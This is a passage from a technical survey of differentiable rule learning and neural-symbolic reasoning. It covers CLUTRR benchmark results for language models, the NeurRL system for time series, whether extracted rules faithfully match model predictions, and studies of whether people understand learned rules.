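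Keeping the reader's confidence in each reading improved accuracy substantially, to 56.5%. Each reading with probability p gets a penalty of −log p, a derived relation gets the penalty of its lowest-penalty derivation, and the answer with the lowest penalty wins. Two readings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a total penalty of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, while two with 0.7 and 0.6 have a total of 0.87. This is the same as choosing the proof with the highest product of probabilities, whereas a neural theorem prover would compare minimums.

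Mohsenvand then trained a small layer to read relations from the language model's internal state, again using only the final answers. Accuracy rose to 64.6%, or to 66.6% when the training stories had two and three links, a setting in which DSR-LM had scored 61.0%. But the new layer named only 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, fewer than before. It used relation names that occur in no story as arbitrary codes, and the rule table converted these into correct answers. A person could read every rule in the table and still misunderstand a proof, because the names in it no longer have their usual meaning.

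### Large language models on CLUTRR

Large language models can also answer the questions without any rule module. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) tested several such models on the full stories. They also tested a method in which the model only extracts the family graph and a symbolic solver applies expert-written rules. The table gives the share of correct answers, with each figure taken from a single run.

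| Model | Direct question | With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | Model reads, expert rules reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.2 | 52.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 57.6 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 28.6 | 55.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 73.2 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

The rules helped every model except GPT-5 with medium reasoning, which did slightly better without them. With expert rules, all the models scored between 65% and 73%, so the remaining errors must come mostly from misreading the stories or from flaws in the benchmark. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues found several test stories with wrong or incomplete answers, so even a perfect system would not score 100%.

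*PBEBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally beat others on CLUTRR, but that the two gpt-oss models did best with a medium amount of reasoning. With more, they often ran out of space before answering. In *SLR* (2025), training on artificial logic problems raised CLUTRR accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on average. Large families remained difficult for the models of early 2025. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o all scored zero at identifying grandsons and aunts in family trees with 40 people, although DeepSeek-R1 had done well with 10 and 20 people.

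*Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) breaks down the results of newer models by chain length. It also tests a way to repair their reasoning. The model writes out its steps, and a program checks each one against a table of rules. If a step is wrong, the program corrects it and the model continues from there. The results table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | 2–3 links | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
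| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with repair | 92.6 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 74.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with repair | 89.6 | 79.7 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57.0 | 43.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B with repair | 73.2 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 61.9 |

The discrete rule learner Popper extracted the rules from the models' written reasoning. Chen and Ma then checked them against CLUTRR's rules and added any that were missing, so the improvement shows the value of having correct rules more than of learning them.

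The two large models rarely chose a wrong rule. About three quarters of their detected errors involved the direction of a relation. If a story says that Mildred is Gerald's daughter, a chain that runs from Mildred to Gerald needs "father", and the models often failed to make this switch. In the small models, choosing a wrong rule was the most common error, at 43% to 49%.

Chen and Ma also had GPT-5.4 extract the facts and used the rules for all the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 92.9% on the shortest chains to 69.5% on the longest, compared with a fall from 89.2% to 59.9% when GPT-5.4 did both steps. Most of the decline therefore remains even when the chaining is exact, which again suggests that reading errors are the main cause.

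The claim that sequence models fail to generalise to longer chains should specify the model and date. It was true of most of the small networks of 2020, which received labelled relations and so had no text to misread. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost about 30 percentage points between the shortest and the longest chains, but much of that loss came from misreading the text. None of these studies ran the newer GPT-6 Astra on CLUTRR. Mohsenvand queried it in November 2026, but only on textbook algorithms.

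### When one chain is not enough

CLUTRR tests only one kind of reasoning. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) points out that a model can solve CLUTRR problems by following a single path from one person to the other, and that many relational models are built on the assumption that such a path is enough. Leading neural models for relational reasoning struggled on NoRA, a new benchmark with everyday relations that do not fit this pattern.

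Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, studied problems where the answer depends on several paths of relations between two regions. The relations describe how regions are positioned, for example touching, overlapping or one inside the other. If region A touches B, and B partly overlaps C, five of the eight possible relations between A and C remain possible. Another path from A to C may rule out some of the five, and only all the paths combined leave a single answer.

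OpenAI's o3-mini received the full table of rules in its prompt. It answered 90% of the questions correctly with a single path of nine steps, 48% with two such paths, and 30% with three, where guessing would give 12.5%. Each o3-mini score comes from only 50 problems. In their written reasoning, two smaller models listed a smaller share of the paths as the number of paths grew.

The best systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods solved these problems almost perfectly, even though they had to learn the table of rules from examples. Khalid and colleagues, however, list the CTP among the methods for which the benchmark was hard. Each CTP rule has a single atom as its head, so it cannot express a conclusion such as "one of these five". Khalid and colleagues also warn that newer models may soon make their findings on o3-mini obsolete.

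### Rules from raw sequences

In all of these tests, the input already consists of names and relations. A heart recording or a day of electricity readings is a list of numbers, which a rule learner first has to turn into symbols. One solution is to train a separate network to recognise the symbols, as Evans and Grefenstette did with handwritten digits, but they had to train that network on digits someone had labelled.

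Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, use the term "explicit label leakage" for a rule learner's dependence on labels for the parts of its input, when it should need labels only for whole examples. Elsewhere in machine learning, "leakage" often means that information about the right answers has slipped into the training data. Their system, NeurRL, avoids this dependence on part labels by finding its own symbols.

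NeurRL cuts each series into short overlapping pieces. A series of 24 numbers yields 22 pieces of length three. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, turns each piece into a vector. The system then groups similar vectors into clusters, usually five, and each cluster becomes a predicate such as pattern2. It also divides the series into about ten regions, so a rule can specify when a pattern occurs.

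Ordinary clustering assigns each piece to the nearest cluster, which is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient. NeurRL uses a softmax over the distances instead:

weight of cluster k = exp(−1000 × distance to k) / Σ_j exp(−1000 × distance to j)

If a piece is 0.010 from one cluster, 0.012 from another, and much further from all the others, the weights of the two nearest clusters are 0.88 and 0.12. If the second distance is 0.020 instead, the first cluster gets almost all the weight. The gradient therefore mostly affects pieces near the border between two clusters.

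For each region, the system adds up the weights of its pieces and converts them into a truth value for each pattern. With five patterns and ten regions, a rule can choose from 50 conditions. As in DFOL, an earlier system from the same research group, each possible rule is a row of weights w that add up to 1. Its output for the truth values x is:

output = max(0, Σ w_i x_i − 0.5) / 0.5

If two conditions each have a weight of 0.5, the output is 1 when both are true and 0 when only one is. Several such layers can follow one another, and a final step joins the rules with "or". After first preparing the autoencoder and the clusters, NeurRL trains everything together on the sum of the losses for reconstructing the pieces, forming tight clusters and predicting the right class.

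Gao and colleagues extract rules with several cut-offs, as in DFOL, and keep the most precise ones. One rule for heart recordings was:

positive(S) ← pattern2(X), region1(X), pattern1(Y), region2(Y)

Here S is the whole recording, and X and Y are pieces of it. Under this rule, a recording belongs to the positive class if the signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and then rises between 30 and 40. The rule was right in 83% of the cases where it applied and covered 89% of the positive examples. The predicate names mean nothing by themselves, so a reader has to look at the highlighted pieces of the curve to see that pattern2 is a fall. For Italian electricity demand, a low value around time points 18 and 19 was enough to indicate the positive class with 99% precision and cover 90% of its examples.

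Gao and colleagues tested NeurRL on 13 public datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on four of them and the average over all 13. The bag-of-words method counts typical pieces of the series, and SSSL learns short shapes that distinguish the classes.

| Dataset | Bag of words | SSSL | NeurRL, extracted rules | NeurRL, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 62.0 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Heart recordings | 95.5 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
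| Italian electricity demand | 81.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 92.3 |
| Lightning | 72.1 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| Average of 13 | 80.1 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 89.1 |

The network was the most accurate on average, but the extracted rules were slightly less accurate than SSSL. The figures for the rules may also be too high, because the researchers used the test data to decide which rules were precise enough to keep. None of the baselines was an LSTM or a transformer, so the results do not show what a user would lose by choosing rules over a sequence model.

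On five datasets, Gao and colleagues also compared NeurRL, which trains everything together, with a version that formed its clusters separately by the ordinary method. NeurRL was faster on all five and learned more accurate rules on four. On the coffee data, it took 42 seconds instead of 313, and its accuracy was 96.4% instead of 89.3%.

### Opening up a sequence model instead

Researchers can also keep the black-box sequence model and work out what it computes. In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal, with the tree written out as a list of links. By examining and altering the network's internal activity, they found that it worked backwards from the goal, moving one link closer to the root in each layer. For longer paths, it worked on several stretches in parallel and joined them.

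This is backward chaining, although nobody built it into the network. The number of layers limits the search much as the depth limit does in a neural theorem prover. The result weakens the argument that a system must consist of rules for people to understand how it reasons. But the task had only one relation and no rules to discover, and the researchers had to analyse the network to find a procedure that a theorem prover has by design.

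Large language models may not use later layers for later steps of reasoning. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reviews studies in which skipping later layers affected a model's predictions less than skipping earlier ones. Those studies found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-step questions. However, they averaged over many words and over tasks whose difficulty was only roughly graded, which could hide such an effect. CLUTRR stories suit the question better because the number of links is known exactly. A model that writes out its reasoning can also keep intermediate results in the text, so it doesn't need a new layer for each step.

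Mohsenvand notes that transformers trained to search graphs fail to learn the task as the graphs grow, and proposes an attention layer that humans can check. The layer has an entry for every pair of people in a text, considers every third person as a possible link between them, and keeps only the best candidates, whereas an ordinary attention layer mixes information from all of them. After training on 1 to 16 statements about who is whose parent, with Qwen2.5-7B reading the text, it correctly answered every test question about ancestors in texts with 1,000 statements. Qwen2.5-7B alone was right 44% of the time, no better than chance.

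Because the trained layer amounts to a finite table, Mohsenvand could check its correctness by proof as well as by testing. Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task, and two checks on the weights proved that each of these layers answers correctly for texts of any length, as long as nobody is their own ancestor. The other five failed the checks, including one that had been right on 3,000 random texts when given unlimited time but was too slow to handle chains of four or more statements in the number of steps available in use. The proofs assume that the language model has read each sentence correctly, and they do not cover the CLUTRR results from text.

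## Whether the extracted rules produce the predictions

A differentiable learner makes its predictions with weights and vectors, and the rules it prints are translated from those. The rules may derive answers that the model does not give, or miss some that it does.

### Soundness and completeness

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) defines precisely when extracted rules match a model's predictions. The rules are sound if the model predicts every fact they derive, and complete if they derive every fact the model predicts. Faithful rules are both sound and complete for every possible set of input facts, not only for the test data.

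Suppose a model predicts 1,000 facts and the extracted rules derive 50, 45 of which the model also predicts. The rules are unsound because they derive five facts that the model doesn't predict, and incomplete because they miss 955 that it does. Perfect agreement on this data wouldn't prove that the rules are sound or complete, because they might still disagree with the model on other data.

Both properties concern whether the rules match the model's predictions, not whether those predictions are true. If a model wrongly predicts that everyone with a sibling has a brother, a rule that makes the same mistake can still be sound. Matching predictions also doesn't guarantee that the rules reflect the model's actual reasoning, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter requirement for an explanation.

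### An answer without the rule

Consider a neural theorem prover (NTP) with three stored facts:

- parent(Abe, Homer)
- parent(Homer, Bart)
- grandparent(Abe, Lisa)

The model has also learned a rule that decodes to grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y). The largest distance between one of the rule's vectors and the predicate it decodes to is 0.45, so the rule's confidence is exp(−0.45) = 0.64. The vectors for Bart and Lisa are 0.1 apart.

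For the query grandparent(Abe, Bart), the proof through the rule scores 0.64. Matching the query directly with the fact grandparent(Abe, Lisa) scores exp(−0.1) = 0.90. The prover of Rocktäschel and Riedel keeps the highest score, so it returns 0.90, and the rule does not contribute to that score. Deleting the fact about Lisa would lower the score to 0.64.

The rule and the shortcut happen to give the same answer for Bart, but not for his friend Milhouse, whose vector is a distance of 0.2 from Lisa's. The query grandparent(Abe, Milhouse) scores exp(−0.2) = 0.82, although no fact connects Milhouse to Abe's family and the decoded rule derives nothing about him. If the user accepts every score above 0.5, the rule doesn't produce all the accepted predictions.

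Soundness depends on the threshold. Whenever the stored facts satisfy the body of the decoded rule exactly, the NTP has a proof through the learned rule that scores 0.64, and other proofs can only raise the final score. The model therefore accepts every fact that a single use of the rule derives when the threshold is 0.5, but when it is 0.7, the model rejects those with no proof that reaches 0.7.

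Decoding to the nearest predicate also adds errors. Suppose the vector for the rule's second condition is at distance 0.60 from parent and 0.62 from guardian. The printed rule contains only parent, but the model matches the condition with guardian facts almost as well, scoring 0.54 for guardian and 0.55 for parent. A small change in training could switch the printed word while barely changing any prediction. If the nearest predicate is at distance 2.0, decoding still prints a normal-looking rule, but no proof that uses the rule can score above 0.14. Another proof will then usually supply the answer.

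### The neighbour rule in the CTP paper

Minervini and colleagues list the following among the rules that their conditional theorem prover (CTP) learned on the Countries data:

neighOf(X, Y) ← neighOf(X, Z), locIn(Z, Y)

The rule is false as written, because it implies that Germany borders Europe, given that Germany borders France and France is in Europe. If its head were locIn, it would be the useful rule that a country is in the same region as its neighbour. Another rule in the list, neighOf(X, Y) ← neighOf(Y, X), is true but can't be used to prove where a country is, which is what every test query in Countries requires.

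The false rule could be a misprint. It could also come from decoding. Minervini and colleagues decoded their CLUTRR rules to the nearest predicate and probably did the same here, so if the head's vector lies between the two predicates, it could have been decoded to the wrong one. Or the CTP may really generate this rule when the goal is about neighbours, a case the test doesn't cover.

The printed rules do not explain the CTP's good results on Countries. They also do not show that the CTP gives neighOf(Germany, Europe) a high score, or that this rule produced its correct answers. Anyone with the trained model could check by scoring that fact and inspecting the rule that the CTP generates for a locIn goal.

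### Why Neural LP's rules miss most of its predictions

Neural LP matches symbols exactly, so it cannot treat Bart as Lisa, but its extracted rules still fail to reproduce the model's predictions. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), which introduced Neural LP, presents the extraction method as a way to visualise a model as rules, a weaker claim than that the rules are equivalent to the model. Tena Cucala and colleagues worked out the exact relationship between the rules and the model.

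The mismatch arises because Neural LP adds up evidence. Put in terms of countries, their main counterexample is a model with one rule of weight 0.5 and a prediction threshold of 0.75:

locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)

A country with one European neighbour gets a score of 0.5 for Europe, so the model makes no prediction. A country with two gets 1.0, and the model places it in Europe. Suppose the extraction method prints the rule that a country with a European neighbour is in Europe. That rule also applies to countries with only one such neighbour, so it is unsound. If the method leaves the rule out, the extracted rules don't explain the predictions for countries with two European neighbours.

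No set of ordinary rules can solve this. A rule that requires two neighbours needs two variables that stand for different countries, and ordinary rules cannot require them to differ. Any rule that applies to a country with two European neighbours will therefore also apply when both variables stand for the same neighbour.

The weights of different rules also add up, so three rules with weights of 0.3 each can together raise a fact's score to 0.9, which none of them could do alone. Soundness is still easy to guarantee if the method prints only rules whose weight exceeds the prediction threshold. Each printed rule is then enough for a prediction by itself, and other evidence cannot cancel it because no weight is negative.

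Such a strict cut-off leaves very few rules. Tena Cucala and colleagues applied it to 12 sets of facts from Freebase, WordNet and NELL, a collection of facts gathered from the web. The rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted on the Freebase and NELL sets, and typically 5% to 30% on the WordNet sets. With a threshold of 0.5, the rules derived none of the predicted facts on any set. A rule's weight in these models is the product of seven numbers that are usually below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008.

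The ranking of the rules can also be misleading. *DRUM* (2019) reports that for both "wife" and "son", two of Neural LP's top three rules were wrong. One of the wrong rules was that someone's brother is their son. Suppose the relations in the first step of a chain have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and those in the second step have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying these gives the four possible chains weights of 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. The second-ranked chain always shares a relation with the top one, so it can rank high without being a good rule.

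### Replacing sums with maximums

Tena Cucala and colleagues restored the match between rules and predictions by replacing every sum in Neural LP with a maximum. In their model, max-Neural-LP, a fact's score is the weight of the best single rule that applies to it, so the score doesn't rise when a second neighbour satisfies that rule or when weaker rules also apply. They proved that the same extraction method yields faithful rules for this model if it uses the prediction threshold as its cut-off.

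The change did little harm to the predictions. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural LP on 11 of the 12 sets, and on one NELL set it scored 60.7% against 12.3%. But on two of the WordNet sets, accuracy fell from 48% to 27% and from 46% to 17%, because Max-Neural-LP made more false predictions. Both models did worse on those two sets than answering "false" every time, which would have been right half the time.

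In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (2024), Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues extended the analysis to DRUM, which adds up the scores of several smaller models. Their example is a system that diagnoses flu only if a patient has been in contact with at least two people who have it. The usual extraction method recovered less than 7% of DRUM's predictions.

They also found an exact translation, using rules that can require two variables to differ:

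diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z₁), diagnose(Z₁, Y), contact(X, Z₂), diagnose(Z₂, Y), Z₁ ≠ Z₂

The drawback is that the exact rules can be long. If a rule has a weight of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, it takes 51 separate matches to exceed the threshold, so the exact rule contains 51 copies of the original body. The method also has to consider exponentially many combinations of different rules. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a method that needs less computation but explains only the predictions on one given dataset. It took less than three minutes on each of their 13 datasets, but its rules can have many conditions and be hard to read.

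Their other solution is to simplify the model. SMDRUM uses maximums inside each smaller model but adds their results, so with three smaller models a single rule may combine three chains. MMDRUM uses maximums throughout and gives ordinary chain rules. The table shows F1 scores in percent on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, version 1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
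| NELL, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WordNet, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

Using faithful chain rules lowered scores little or not at all on Freebase and family relations, but on the four WordNet sets, MMDRUM scored 6 to 14 points lower than DRUM. In the WordNet row of the table, all of DRUM's positive predictions were correct, compared with 57% of MMDRUM's. MMDRUM also cannot express a rule such as citizenOf(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, Y), livesIn(X, Y), because the rule's two conditions do not form a chain.

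The theorems about Neural LP and DRUM do not cover neural theorem provers (NTPs). An NTP already takes the maximum over its proofs instead of adding up their evidence. Its incompleteness comes from soft matches, which replacing sums with maximums would not remove.

### Graph networks with no sound rules

Researchers have since asked the same question about graph neural networks, which were not designed to learn rules. Such a network gives each constant a vector, then updates it over several layers by combining it with the vectors of constants linked to that constant by facts. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studied R-GCN, a popular version that adds up the linked constants' vectors and allows negative weights.

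Negative weights are a problem because they let added facts cancel a prediction. Suppose the facts in a rule's body add 2 to a score, each link of another kind subtracts 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The model predicts the rule's conclusion until a constant has 16 such links, which lower its score to 0.4. An ordinary rule still derives its conclusion no matter how many facts are added, so this rule is unsound.

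Morris and colleagues found that, after normal training, adding facts could cancel predictions for every predicate in every dataset they tried. No ordinary rule was sound for any of these models, even though many had high or nearly perfect accuracy. Some of the datasets came from rules as simple as "if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y)". Setting near-zero weights to zero during training gave the models some sound rules but lowered their accuracy, and doing so more aggressively increased both effects.

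Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average over neighbours instead of summing them. They allowed no negative weights, but adding facts can still lower an average. Suppose a rule says that anyone with a rich friend is happy. Adding a thousand poor friends would reduce the rich friend's contribution to the average to almost nothing. If the model still predicts happiness in every such case, having any friend must be enough, so the simpler rule "anyone with a friend is happy" is also sound. They proved that for a large class of rules, every sound rule reduces to simple ones of this kind.

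This leaves a finite number of rules to check. On a dataset about universities, the models without negative weights were 91.5% accurate, compared with 97.1% when negative weights were allowed. One of their sound rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in these data have no incoming links, so a model had learned to accept things it had no information about. Without negative weights, further facts could not lower the score below that starting point. Another model had learned that everyone who advises someone is an assistant professor. These rules are false, but they describe the models correctly, and they could not have been detected from the accuracy figure.

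Averaging also hid rules that were in the data. Researchers added the consequences of symmetry rules to a version of WordNet, and the averaging models were 100% accurate on it but had almost no sound rules. All the original rules had been sound for networks that sum the values of neighbouring nodes, also without negative weights. Whether a correct rule can describe a network therefore depends on the operation the network uses.

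Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound rule for a single prediction by describing everything near the constant in question. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, but simple rules could replace them for all but 22 of about 1,990 correct predictions. *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) characterised a broad family of graph networks with logic programs, which suggests that faithful translation is also possible for systems not built to produce rules.

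### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Rules that produce the predictions can still mislead readers if their symbols do not mean what their names suggest. This problem, called a reasoning shortcut, can arise whenever a network learns to recognise symbols from the final answers alone.

Suppose a system sees pictures of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether they differ. It has the correct rule and learns only to read the digits. A reader that confuses 0 and 1 every time gets every answer right:

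| Pictures | What the system reads | Do they differ? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no |

The rule is true and produces every answer, but an explanation such as "the first digit is 1" is false in every case. More training pictures of the same kind would not help, because swapping 0 and 1 never causes an error. The mistake appears when someone reuses the digit reader for another question, such as whether both digits are 1. The system would then answer yes for two zeros and no for two ones. Training on both questions together would rule out the swap.

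∂ILP took a similar shortcut with its reversed digit symbols, and so did Mohsenvand's family-story system when it used relation names as arbitrary codes. Systems that avoid label leakage (NeurRL's term) are particularly at risk because they have no labels to tie their symbols to meanings.

Without labels, a user can train the system several times from different random starts. Nothing in the two-digit task favours the correct reading over the swapped one, so some runs should learn each. It is a warning sign if runs that answer equally well learn different readings. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the reading is correct, because they may all share a bias towards the same wrong one.

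### When the rules are the model

Discrete ILP avoids the translation problem. Popper, MaxSynth and ILASP3 output a program that itself makes the predictions, so it is faithful by construction. The program can still be wrong, as MaxSynth's short program for minimal decay was, but a reader can see the rules that cause the wrong answers. If a neural network supplies the input facts, a shortcut in the symbols is still possible.

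A user can get the same guarantee from a differentiable learner by discarding the model and keeping only its extracted rules, but the original model's accuracy then no longer applies. For example, the rules extracted from GLIDR and NeurRL performed worse than the models themselves, and rules extracted from Neural LP with the strict cut-off would lose most of that model's predictions.

Exact rules remove some of the model's errors, such as the conclusion that Abe is Milhouse's grandparent. But they also lose the link between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, the extra support from a second piece of evidence, and the scores used to rank answers. Anyone who needs these features has to keep the model and accept that the rules describe only part of it.

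### Checks on extracted rules

Most of these checks need only the trained model, its rules and some facts:

- Run the model and the rules on the same facts and count the disagreements in both directions. Include facts unlike the training data, because a match on familiar data may not hold elsewhere.
- Give the model only the facts in a rule's body and see whether it predicts the head. Morris and colleagues also repeat the test with several variables standing for the same constant. A failure proves that the rule is unsound. Success in every case proves soundness only for models in which new facts can't lower a score and the names of constants don't matter, so it is not a proof for an NTP, where each constant has its own vector.
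- Ask the model about a constant with no informative facts. A positive answer may reveal a rule with an empty body, like the one about publications.
- For an important prediction, delete the rule that supposedly explains it and score the query again. If the score stays the same, look at the winning proof for a soft match between different constants.
- Print the distances to the two nearest predicates with every decoded rule. A large distance, or two that are almost equal, means that the printed name is unreliable.
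- Measure how often the rule is true. Gao and colleagues divide the number of cases in which both body and head hold by the number in which the body holds. If the body holds in 200 cases and the head in 150 of them, the precision is 0.75. A correct rule can also score below 1 if facts are missing from the data. They call their cut-off for this measure a "soundness filter", but it compares the rule with the data, not with the model.
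- If a network reads the symbols, label a small sample of its inputs by hand and check what each symbol stands for. In the two-digit example, a single labelled picture would expose the swap.

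## Whether people understand and trust the rules

Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) write in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. Several experiments have tested whether reading learned rules helps people answer questions correctly, with mixed results. Most used rules from discrete learners such as Metagol. In one study, people edited the rules of a differentiable learner that does not use backward chaining. None of the studies described here tested the neural theorem prover (NTP) or its successors on people.

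The results are still somewhat relevant to these provers, because a rule reads the same whichever system learned it. But readers of an NTP's rules would also need to know how many of its predictions those rules account for.

### Students who read a learned rule

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment in which a system met Michie's standard of ultra-strong machine learning. People did better after reading the learned rules than after studying the training examples alone. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of families. All 43 participants were cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in Prolog and logic.

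One group of 22 students saw examples of the relation and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was correct. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test with new cases. They then read the rules that Metagol had learned and averaged 5.24 on a second test of the same kind. The other 21 students saw the rules before taking any test and averaged 4.33, so practice on the first test can't explain most of the improvement.

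The score of 1.76 is lower than guessing would give. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so a student who guessed on those would average at least 2.5. Many students probably answered "don't know", and part of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer.

The experiment shows that trained readers can apply a short, correct rule that they could not find on their own. It does not show whether people with no training in logic could do the same. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still cites it as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and argues that such learning should be a central goal for AI systems that do science.

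### When explanations help and when they harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a simple game and found that correct rules can also make people worse at a task. They first tried noughts and crosses with London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, but the explanations had no consistent effect in any group. Many of the adults already knew the game well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed.

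The researchers then disguised the game as one about islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A variant of Metagol learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, two marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
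- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block, and leaves a position that you can still win in two.

The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online workers with middling scores on a first test. Both groups saw the correct answers during training, and one also received explanations of the rules in words and pictures. On a second test, the explanations made no difference to performance on one-move wins, improved it on two-move wins (p = 0.028), and reduced it on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

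Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule has to be short enough to learn, and applying it has to take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. They estimate the effort by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. An atom such as move(S1, S2) counts as 3, and a full board counts as 10. By this measure the one-move rule saves no effort, because a person applying it still has to look for the winning move.

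Written in full, the three-move rule needs seven clauses. Judging by how participants described their own strategies, online workers could manage about two clauses and students about four. No participant described the three-move strategy well. These limits come from the same experiment they are meant to explain, so the results fit the theory but do not test it independently. A trial with students in Bamberg was too small to provide that test, since the analysis included only nine people, two of them in the group without explanations.

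### Putting learned rules into words

A long rule may be easier to learn in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), online workers sorted fruit by weight, using a balance scale to compare two pieces at a time. Some first learned to merge two sorted rows into one, with or without explanations based on rules from a version of Metagol. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the study, reports that the explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient method that builds a sorted list by repeated merging.

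In both the game and the sorting study, researchers wrote templates by hand to turn rules into sentences, which takes expert work for every new subject. In 2025, Ai and colleagues therefore tried using language models instead. Participants had to choose the first test for finding a single fault in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them two and six gives 0.81 bits.

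A discrete learner called Hopper learned this strategy as a logic program. Language models then described the program, summarised the descriptions in plain English and graded the results. The researchers chose from the explanations with the highest grades, but rejected some because those explanations ignored the structure of the circuit and would have taught people the wrong strategy.

The analysis covered 144 people: 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32) or on two related problems, one about blocked water pipes (p = 0.85) and one about finding a number in an ordered list (p = 0.41).

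Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given expert explanations scored higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over learning alone. This subgroup comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Yet the language models used as judges had rated the generated explanations above the handwritten templates that had helped people in the game and sorting studies. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the generated ones were long, and the judges did not penalise length. The generated explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models might do better, particularly if prompted to be brief.

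*Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) used language models to explain rules that AMIE, a discrete learner, had found in large collections of facts. Three trained annotators rated the explanations for correctness and clarity. The explanations improved when the prompt stated each variable's type, such as a sports championship. A language model's ratings agreed strongly with the annotators'. But neither set of ratings measures whether readers can use a rule, and in the circuit study high ratings did not predict whether they could.

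### What makes a rule set hard to read

The first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues included two programs that define the same relation. With the variables renamed, the longer one has eight rules:

- p(W, Z) ← father(W, X), father(X, Y), father(Y, Z)
- p(W, Z) ← father(W, X), father(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)
- p(W, Z) ← father(W, X), mother(X, Y), father(Y, Z)
- p(W, Z) ← father(W, X), mother(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)
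- p(W, Z) ← mother(W, X), father(X, Y), father(Y, Z)
- p(W, Z) ← mother(W, X), father(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)
- p(W, Z) ← mother(W, X), mother(X, Y), father(Y, Z)
- p(W, Z) ← mother(W, X), mother(X, Y), mother(Y, Z)

The shorter one has three rules and an invented predicate, p1:

- p(W, Z) ← p1(W, X), p1(X, Y), p1(Y, Z)
- p1(W, X) ← father(W, X)
- p1(W, X) ← mother(W, X)

Both programs mean that W is a great-grandparent of Z. The first has 96 symbols and the second has 24, counting each occurrence of a predicate or variable. A reader has to check that the first program covers all eight combinations of father and mother, and could easily overlook a missing one. To understand the second, the reader has to work out that p1 means "parent".

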